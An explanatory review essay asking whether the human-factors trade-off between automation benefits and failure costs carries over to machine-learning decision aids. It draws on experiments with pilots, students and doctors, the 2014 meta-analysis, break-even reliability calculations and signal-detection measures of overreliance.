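# Do the trade-offs of earlier automation research hold for machine-learning decision support?

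## What earlier research found about recommendations, information and automation failures

Decision support is help that a machine gives to a person who still has to make the decision. Examples include a cockpit display that diagnoses ice on an aircraft's wings and a program that marks suspicious patches on mammograms. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on automation since at least the 1970s, sometimes with pilots or air traffic controllers and more often with students at a simulated control panel. Their best-known finding is that the more of a task the automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall the farthest.

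The same research found that the trade-off was steepest between aids that only inform and aids that recommend an action. Machine-learning systems now advise people on diagnoses, forecasts and whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and many of them make recommendations. If the older finding carries over, showing people the model's answer makes them more accurate on ordinary cases and less accurate on cases the model gets wrong. Whether it carries over depends on what the older experiments measured, which was narrower than people usually describe it.

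### Stages, levels and degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out the scheme that most of this research uses. It sorts automation by which of four stages of human information processing the machine takes over. On a hospital ward, for example, a monitor highlights abnormal readings (information acquisition), software combines the readings into a diagnosis (information analysis) and recommends a drug and a dose (decision and action selection), and an infusion pump delivers the drug (action implementation). The stages are partly independent, so a doctor can accept an automated diagnosis and choose the treatment alone, or make the diagnosis alone and accept an automated treatment recommendation.

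Each stage can be automated at different levels, depending on how much the software does. At a low level of action selection, the software lists some options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it decides without human input.

Stage and level together give the degree of automation. One aid has a higher degree of automation than another if it is at a later stage, a higher level, or both, as long as it is not behind on either. Researchers can use this to rank two aids, but not to measure how much more one automates than the other. They also can't rank a pair in which one aid does a great deal at an early stage and the other does a little at a late one, because nobody has a way to weigh stage against level. The older experiments mostly avoided such pairs, but AI aids are harder to rank.

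The scheme also places diagnosis in the second stage, information analysis, even though a diagnosis names an answer. That makes sense for an engineer who must still work out how to repair the fault, but for a radiologist whose whole job is the diagnosis, the same output is a recommendation.

### The errors people make with an aid

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Both are outcomes that researchers can count when the true answer is known.

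Automation bias is a proposed cause of some of those outcomes. Mosier and Skitka described it in 1996 as the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can produce errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm.

The out-of-the-loop effect is a separate problem, in which a person who has been watching automation instead of doing the task takes over more slowly or less well when the automation stops. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes it to the loss of manual skill and of situation awareness, meaning an ongoing understanding of what the system is doing and will do next. In a standard demonstration by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants doing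 a planning task took longer to decide once they lost automated support, and the slowdown was greatest in the group whose expert system had done the most for them.

Overreliance requires an aid that is running but wrong, while the out-of-the-loop effect requires one that has stopped. People often call both "failure", which causes much of the difficulty in comparing old results with new ones.

### Three experiments that compared status with recommendation

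Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran one of the earliest direct comparisons, using a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfectly reliable aid gave some participants status information about a target and others a recommendation. Both kinds of help improved performance to a similar extent when the aid was right, but performance suffered more among participants who had received recommendations when it was wrong.

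Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested decision aids for in-flight icing in a simulator with 27 pilots, nine per group. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, and the two conditions call for different handling. One group had no aid, one had a status display that identified the type of icing, and one had a command display that also recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing, and the displays were accurate on some and inaccurate on others. Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop was larger with the command display, especially when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, pilots mostly erred by following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The groups were small, but the participants were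 trained pilots, and the same error could be fatal in a real aircraft.

The third experiment, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), used a military targeting task. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) describe a similar task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. A map shows three enemy units, a headquarters and several friendly units. The participant has ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to engage it, based on distances to the friendly units and headquarters. Rovira and colleagues compared an aid that supplied information with three levels of decision automation. Every version improved performance when its output was accurate. When recommendations were inaccurate, participants were less accurate than they were without help, and the loss was largest when the aid named a single best engagement.

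The 2012 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effects are, though it tested only an aid that made recommendations and was mainly about a gene that affects dopamine levels. One hundred participants, in two groups chosen by genotype, completed 200 trials with an aid that was right on 80% of them. Accuracy rose from 83.9% without the aid to 89.9% with it in one group, and from 82.5% to 87.6% in the other, even though people did markedly worse on the 40 trials with bad advice than on the rest. Everyone did the unaided trials first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

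An aid can therefore cause overreliance and still leave people better off on average. Suppose an aid is right in a share *r* of cases. Compared with plain information, a recommendation adds *g* to accuracy in those cases and takes away *c* in the others. The recommendation comes out ahead when

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *c*.

When a system's recommendations are right 80% of the time, plain information gives better average results only if wrong recommendations hurt performance more than four times as much as right ones improve it. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in aviation. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that in high-risk work a status display may be preferable to recommendations unless the designer can assume perfect reliability.

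### The 2014 meta-analysis

Single experiments like these gave mixed results, partly because they were small. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation, with unaided work always at the bottom, and once by performance. Conditions tied in the performance ranking unless the difference between them was statistically significant. For each experiment the researchers then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged the results across experiments.

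| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 |

As the trade-off predicts, more automation went with better routine performance, lighter workload, poorer situation awareness and poorer manual performance afterwards. The evidence for better routine performance is solid, but the evidence for the drawbacks is weaker. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, four found no relation and two found that awareness improved with more automation.

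The four researchers then picked out the six experiments in which the comparison crossed from information analysis to action selection. There, the correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown went from −.34 to −.90. They interpreted this as evidence of a critical boundary between the two kinds of automation. They argued that once the machine chooses, people stop generating actions themselves and so lose some of the understanding they would need to take over. They based this explanation on memory research, which finds that people remember what they have produced better than what they have read.

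Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) argued that their process-control data contradicted the trade-off in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not measure routine performance and may have had too little statistical power.

### Where the −.90 comes from

The correlation of −.90 is unusually strong for behavioural research, but it rests on only two of the six boundary-crossing experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after an automation breakdown. Both experiments came from the same laboratory in Berlin and used the same simulation. Their correlations were −.82 and −1, which average to about −.9.

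The first of the two is an experiment in which Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor, the students had to find it and keep the oxygen in range until the repair was done. There were four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that displayed a diagnosis of each fault. The third group's aid also listed recommended actions, which the students had to carry out themselves. The fourth group's aid gave the same information and carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were on only in the middle three blocks, so that comparing the first and last blocks would show what the students had lost.

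The students had lost very little skill. The share of faults they diagnosed correctly by hand did not change significantly, and they found faults faster in the last block than in the first, presumably through practice. The only sign of lost skill was in how long the oxygen stayed out of range. Students who had worked with the diagnosis or the recommendations improved on this measure, while those whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the effect was significant only after they combined the first two aided groups and compared them with the third.

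The published correlation has exactly this pattern inside it. With tied ranks the usual formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂)],

where *P* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* and *D* are the pairs on which the two rankings agree and disagree, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the ties in each ranking. Three aids make three pairs. If the diagnosing and recommending aids tie and the acting aid is worse than both, the result is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82. So the number records a loss between recommending and acting. Between diagnosing and recommending, it records a tie.

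The second experiment could not have found a loss at that step either, because none of its aids recommended an action without also carrying it out. It tested 32 students, once by day and once after more than 20 hours awake, and compared an aid that only diagnosed with one that also acted. With only two aids, the correlation can only be −1, 0 or +1, so the −1 does not measure the size of the loss.

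The +.68 correlation for routine performance has a milder version of the same problem. Unaided work ranks lowest, so part of the correlation reflects the gain from having any aid. In the Berlin experiment, students found faults in 28.3 seconds with the diagnosis and 28.5 with the recommendations. They were faster only with the aid that acted, at 20.9 seconds.

Experiments with acting aids have not all produced the same result. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using an earlier version of the simulation, found better manual performance after the most automated aid. That aid acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval, and participants seem to have spent the interval checking the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues point out that time pressure also differed between the groups and that practice effects were strong, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that what the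 operator does while the aid is working may matter as much as the aid's level of automation.

### Breakdowns and wrong advice

The second limit is the narrow meaning of "failure". For the values −.34 and −.90, failure meant that the automation had stopped working completely and the operator had to do the whole task by hand. Onnasch and her colleagues counted following wrong advice separately, as an indirect sign of poor situation awareness, and combined it with questionnaires and tests of what operators knew about the state of the system.

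In practice, the meta-analysis included very little of the evidence on wrong recommendations. It used Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues for routine performance, but none of the three supplied data on situation awareness or on manual work after a breakdown. On the harms of automation, therefore, the experiments people cite for the danger of wrong recommendations and the correlations they cite for the harm from automation failure are separate bodies of evidence.

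Manzey and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the same students and found different results for each. Late in the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid displayed a wrong one. The students had been told beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Even so, six of the 14 students with the diagnosing aid followed it (42.9%), as did seven of the 14 with the recommending aid (50%) and five of the 14 with the acting aid (35.7%). In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Having an aid thus made a large difference, but the experiment detected no effect of the degree of automation. With groups this small, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Similar figures were also to be expected because all three aids displayed the same false diagnosis, so the mistake was already complete at the second stage.

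Of the 18 students who followed the aid's false diagnosis, only seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was false. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the numbers did not fit. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace, as if they were not taking the numbers in. Manzey and colleagues then tested 88 more students, stopping the simulation right after each student's decision and asking what they had checked and seen. They concluded that people can make the same error by checking too little, by checking without attention, or by noticing the contradiction and following the aid anyway. If so, a log of which readings a person opened is poor evidence that they considered them.

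People's experience with the aid also affected how they used it. In earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues with similar simulations, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its output unchecked. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure changed behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

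An experiment on machine-learning advice repeats the test that Sarter and Schroeder ran with pilots if it gives one group a model's answer and another group only the evidence, then compares them on cases where the model is wrong. It also needs cases where the model is right, because the trade-off can't be observed without them. An experiment that compares a model's advice with no advice tests whether the aid helps or misleads, but not whether recommending an answer is worse than only providing information. To test the effect behind the −.34 and the −.90, researchers have to let people work with the system for a while, then take it away and measure how well they do the job alone.

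## Ranking AI assistance by degree of automation and measuring its costs

To test whether the routine-failure trade-off holds for AI aids, researchers need to rank the aids by degree of automation and measure the benefits and drawbacks of each.

### An order for AI aids

The table ranks six common kinds of help from the lowest degree of automation to the highest, using the example of a moderator who must decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules.

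| Aid | What the moderator gets | What the moderator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | The relevant rule and similar past posts | Interprets the evidence and decides |
| Explanation without an answer | The words that most influenced a model, but not its verdict | Weighs those words and decides |
| Answer | The verdict that the post breaks the rule | Accepts or rejects it |
| Answer with an explanation | The verdict and the words behind it | Accepts or rejects it, perhaps after checking the reasons |
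| Drafted output | A finished removal notice | Edits, approves or discards it |
| AI deciding alone | Nothing, or a log afterwards | Reviews a sample at most |

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, propose a coarser ranking with four tiers. In the lowest tier, people do all the analysis themselves, though software may prompt them with questions. In the second, AI supplies insight, including through hypothesis-driven aiding, which gives evidence for and against each possible answer. In the third, the system analyses the case and recommends an answer while the person supervises. In the highest, the system decides alone. The paper argues from earlier theory and reports no experiment, and it presents the tiers as examples along a spectrum.

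Some placements are open to dispute. Holmberg and colleagues treat hypothesis-driven aiding as partial automation of the analysis stage, while *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) treats it as a lower level of automation at the decision stage. Both put it below a recommendation, so the disagreement doesn't change the ranking. Drafts are harder to place. A finished removal notice automates a later stage than a bare verdict does. But a notice that leaves the verdict blank automates the writing and not the choice, so that notice and a bare verdict are one of the pairs the scheme can't rank.

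Holmberg and colleagues put a system in the same tier whether or not it makes people answer before they see its recommendation, because in both cases the machine does its own full analysis and the person has to make sense of the result.

### Whether an explanation adds automation

The biggest dispute is over whether adding an explanation to an answer increases the degree of automation. An explanation supplies some of the reasoning that the person would otherwise do, which suggests that it does. But it also gives the person something to check, and a reason that makes no sense can expose a wrong answer. De Vries and colleagues take the first view, at least in their labels. The system they call more automated both recommends a treatment and gives reasons for it.

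People's behaviour could show whether explanations work like extra automation or as a check on the AI, which the definition of degree of automation leaves open. If they work like extra automation, people should follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, whereas if they work as a check, people should get better at telling right advice from wrong.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found an effect closer to that of extra automation. Explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but they also made people more likely to abandon a correct answer than no explanation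 did. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) found that highlighting influential words helped people accept correct advice, with no detectable rise in their acceptance of wrong advice. It is safest to treat the two aids as tied until an experiment separates them.

### Gains, losses and break-even reliability

The earlier inequality compared a recommendation with plain information. To compare people who have an aid with people who work unaided on the same cases, let *g* be the accuracy gained where the aid is right, and *h* the accuracy lost where it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, its net gain is

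*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*.

The aid breaks even when its reliability is

*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

When an aid doesn't give an answer, one workable option is to count it as "right" if the model behind the display would have answered correctly.

In an invented example, a recommendation improves performance by 15 percentage points when the model is right (*g*) and reduces it by 20 when the model is wrong (*h*). An information display has a *g* of 6 and an *h* of 2. If the model is right 75% of the time, the recommendation's net gain is 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20, or 6.25 points, and the display's is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2, or 4 points. The recommendation is better on average, even though it does ten times as much harm when the model is wrong. The two tie when the model is right about 66.7% of the time, and below that the display is better. The recommendation is worse than no aid if the model is right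 less than about 57% of the time, and the display only if it is right less than 25% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. It compared advised and unadvised people with a third arrangement, in which a second person breaks ties between the first person and the AI. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a *g* of about 5.5 points and an *h* of about 5.3. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the net gain from advice was about 3 points. Advice would break even if the AI were right roughly 49% of the time. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and none is for an information-only aid.

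This formula, too, counts all errors equally, and it ignores time. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) had already set out a fuller calculation for choosing between a person and a machine. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how common failures are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) weighs time against accuracy by reworking an experiment in which business consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, a model from 2023. Consultants given the model finished 6.8 minutes sooner, but their accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 84.5% for those without it. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if catching and fixing a wrong answer took less than the equivalent of about 49 minutes of a consultant's time.

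### Why losses may grow as the AI improves

The break-even formula holds *h* fixed, but *h* probably varies. Checking advice takes effort, and the more often the advice is right, the less often checking finds an error. People who notice this will check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Suppose the model in the invented example improves from 75% to 90%. If *h* stays at 20, the damage from wrong recommendations falls from 5 points of overall accuracy to 2. If people become less careful and *h* rises to 50, the damage stays at 5 points, although the model makes 60% fewer mistakes. The recommendation still beats the information display on average, by 8.5 points to 5.2 if nothing else changes, but the better model doesn't help someone who cares mostly about the worst errors.

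There is some evidence for this, much of it indirect. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a weaker one. *Counting the Bandages* reports a similar pattern in AI reviewers. When 30% of drafts had errors, a reviewer told that the rate was 3% checked less and let more errors through. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which advice leads a decision-maker to stop gathering information. The value of the decisions falls by about 17.6%, but the decision-maker is better off overall because of the effort saved. Checking less may therefore be rational for the person doing it even when it is bad for the patient.

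A more capable AI can also lead to worse decisions even if people check its output as much as before. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that rely partly on the same evidence. Someone who treats the AI's view as independent counts the shared evidence twice. If that person gives the AI full weight and already holds more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make the final decision less accurate. But when Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset of people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot, they found that people gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

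Trusting a weak aid too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that people who trust a poor alarm too much can do worse than they would alone, while people who trust it too little lose only its small benefit. In an experiment reported in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to detect a signal, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not.

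### Errors that accuracy hides

Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell cases with a tumour, say, from cases without one. The criterion, written *c*, is how much evidence the person needs before saying that a tumour is there. With *H* for the share of tumours the person reports (hits) and *F* for the share of healthy cases the person wrongly calls tumours (false alarms),

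*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *Z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative *c* means a readiness to say yes, and a positive *c* means caution.

Two radiologists can be equally accurate but make different errors. Suppose each reads 100 scans with tumours and 100 without. If one finds 80 tumours and raises 20 false alarms, and the other finds 90 and raises 30, both are right on 80% of scans. Their sensitivity (d′) is similar, at 1.68 and 1.81, but their criteria (c) are 0 and −0.38. The second misses half as many tumours but sends ten more healthy people for further tests. If an aid changed the first radiologist's results to match the second's, a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect.

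A shift in criterion can be a correct response to advice rather than a bias. Meyer and Kuchar point out that people should require less evidence of a problem after an alarm and more when there is none. A single *c* for all cases averages over both adjustments, so researchers should also report *c* separately for each kind of advice.

Equal accuracy can also hide differences in how people use advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten. A person who follows all ten recommendations scores 70% and accepts all three of the AI's mistakes. A person who follows only four recommendations, all of them correct, and overrides the other six also scores 70%, because they correct the three mistakes but reject three correct recommendations.

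Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance on AI by having people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Across the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, relative AI reliance was 34% and relative self-reliance was 80%. People mostly kept their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also made them miss a lot of good advice.

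Both relative measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person. The ordinary count of overreliance includes these cases, so it also counts mistakes people would have made alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used the ordinary approach and ten used the relative measures.

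The relative measures also have a drawback, which is that people must answer before seeing the AI's output, and giving that first answer may anchor them to it. In many workplaces, people see the AI's output from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used the answer-first procedure, and 20 tested lay people, so they are weaker evidence than they seem about professionals who work this way. *g* and *h* are more useful in those settings because a separate unaided group can supply the comparison.

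Perfect reliance is also an unfair standard. If people can't tell which advice is wrong, and the AI is better than they are, they do best by following it every time, but they are then counted as overrelying whenever it errs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

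### What a fair replication needs

Studies need an unaided group that works on the same cases as the aided groups. De Vries and colleagues compared two fracture-diagnosis systems with 21 doctors and medical students, but nobody worked without a system, so the results can't show whether either system was better than working alone. The cases an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. In data from Berger and colleagues, when the first person and the AI disagreed, a second person working without advice was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% if it was wrong. Without an unaided group working on the same cases, researchers would blame the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

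The degree of automation also has to vary within one study, because values of *g* from, say, a study of dermatologists and a study of hotel reviews differ for too many reasons to attribute the difference to automation. Every group should also get help from the same model, with the same errors on the same cases. If one group's aid fails on easy cases and another's on hard ones, the difference in *h* may be unrelated to what the aids displayed.

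Benk and Miller (2026) come close to this design in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They assigned 290 people to one of five conditions, from no AI to recommendations with various additions, and kept the puzzles and the AI's outputs fixed. They also measured the criterion and found that recommendations shifted it while accuracy stayed about the same. The design is a better model for later work than the task, because the participants were lay people judging word puzzles.

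The hardest requirement is a realistic error rate. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time, but chose the cases so that it was wrong on half of them. People who got plain advice were 1.6 points less accurate than they had been alone. By a rough calculation from their reliance scores, the same advice would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points at the model's normal error rate. This assumes that they would have behaved the same way and that their own accuracy did not depend on whether the model was right.

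People who rarely encounter errors may stop looking for them, so researchers can't test with many errors and adjust the average afterwards. But testing at a realistic error rate takes many participants. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who works through 20 cases will encounter one error on average, so a group of 100 people will provide only about 100 observations of what happens when the advice is wrong.

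## What happens when an AI recommendation is wrong

Doctors who see a wrong AI diagnosis do much worse than doctors who see a correct one. Several of the best-known experiments compared wrong advice only with correct advice, so it is harder to establish how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with no AI.

### Three experiments with doctors

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-ray cases to 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of the physicians, 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Two of the eight diagnoses, chosen at random for each physician, were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced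 radiologist.

The radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made errors on both of the cases that came with wrong advice.

The 40-point gap doesn't measure the harm from bad advice, because nobody diagnosed the cases without advice. The scoring also inflates accuracy on the cases with wrong advice, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too. A physician who never looked at the X-rays and agreed with a random 70% of the proposed diagnoses would score 70% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice, also a 40-point gap. The gap therefore partly reflects how readily physicians agree with advice in general.

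The label on the advice had no detectable effect on accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues also found no detectable difference between advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI. Their 295 lay participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and the advice they received was wrong half the time. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a readiness to accept advice from any source.

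The face experiment also shows how much an estimate of harm depends on the baseline. Participants judged faces correctly about 76% of the time when the AI's advice was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues compare these results with a baseline of 67% from earlier research, which implies a gain of 9 points from right advice and a loss of 12 from wrong advice. But they had selected faces that people in that earlier research judged correctly about 72% of the time. With 72% as the baseline, the gain is only 4 points and the loss is 17.

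In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

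When the AI's suggestions were right, the least and most experienced groups were less than three points apart, though the 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A hospital that checked its radiologists' work only on cases the AI got right would hardly notice a difference between the two groups.

Later reviews often describe these results as a fall. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), for example, reports that accuracy collapsed from roughly 80%. But the radiologists reached that figure with correct suggestions, not alone, so the size of the loss is unknown. The scoring also matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with trainee doctors, groups BI-RADS categories by the care they lead to,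 so a reader who picks category 4 instead of 5 is still counted as right. This makes errors look rarer than they would if only the exact category were correct.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided work. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. The clinicians worked through two cases alone and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

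The clinicians alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, to about 62%. When explanations were added, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased model lowered it by 9.1, but the difference between the 11.3-point and 9.1-point losses could easily be due to chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the biased model's explanations obviously faulty, with the model focusing entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected clinicians to notice. The same article reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

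The loss of 11 points and the gap of 60 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the loss was small. Clinicians made three judgments about each patient, and if the biased model was wrong about only one, the loss on that diagnosis was larger than the average loss.

These figures give a rough break-even point. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard model for some patients and like the biased one for others. Without explanations, its advice would improve average accuracy only if it behaved like the standard model for more than about 80% of patients. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 5.2 points, and that uncertainty alone means the break-even point could be anywhere between 68% and 96%.

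### Trials from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested doctors who use chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined whether physicians trained in AI would still follow bad advice when using the chatbot was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

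The course and the freedom to ignore the chatbot therefore did not fully protect the physicians. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped. This comparison, too, is between flawed and error-free advice, so we don't know how the physicians would have done without the chatbot.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) has a better baseline than the mammography experiment because it compares readers with their own unaided work. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, and in some of the scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers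 stayed at 63.3%. The ordering by experience matches the mammography experiment. It is more believable than the exact size of the changes, since each percentage rests on only 30 ratings.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below the baseline.

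Most of this evidence comes from still images and written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised trials of diagnostic support from language models have used written cases or structured tasks. It tested a voice-based assistant during simulated consultations and also reports signs of overreliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

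Researchers also planted the errors in many of these experiments. The results show how doctors respond to a wrong answer, but not how often a current system would give them one, or whether its mistakes would be as easy to spot.

### How reliability, hidden errors and effort change the loss

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied an AI's reliability and its type of error separately. Paid online workers saw images of ten letters on a cloudy background and decided whether any was a perfect T. The other letters were near-copies with the crossbar slightly off centre. In the first experiment, participants working alone were right 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts.

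In the other four experiments, a simulated AI drew a box around any letter it classified as a T. It could box the wrong letter (a false alarm) or miss a T and draw no box. Unlike a real system's errors, its errors occurred on images that were no harder than the rest.

The table shows how often people gave the right answer despite the AI's error. The second experiment used only workers with a "master" rating, which the platform gives for consistently good work. The fourth reused the same images but didn't require the rating. Its figures come from the group whose instructions treated all images as equally important.

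| AI accuracy | False alarms caught, master workers | Missed Ts found, master workers | False alarms caught, other workers | Missed Ts found, other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 41% | 28% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 55% | 30% |

People caught false alarms more easily than misses because they could check a false alarm by looking at the letter in the box. To catch a miss, they had to search the whole image, even though the absence of a box suggested there was nothing to find. The chest X-ray experiment has a similar pattern. Gaube and colleagues found large gaps between results with right and wrong advice on two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook it.

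With the 70% accurate AI, workers without the master rating found only 28% of the target Ts it had missed, compared with 74% for similar workers without AI. This drop doesn't show in their overall accuracy, which was 83%, slightly higher than the 80% for people working without AI.

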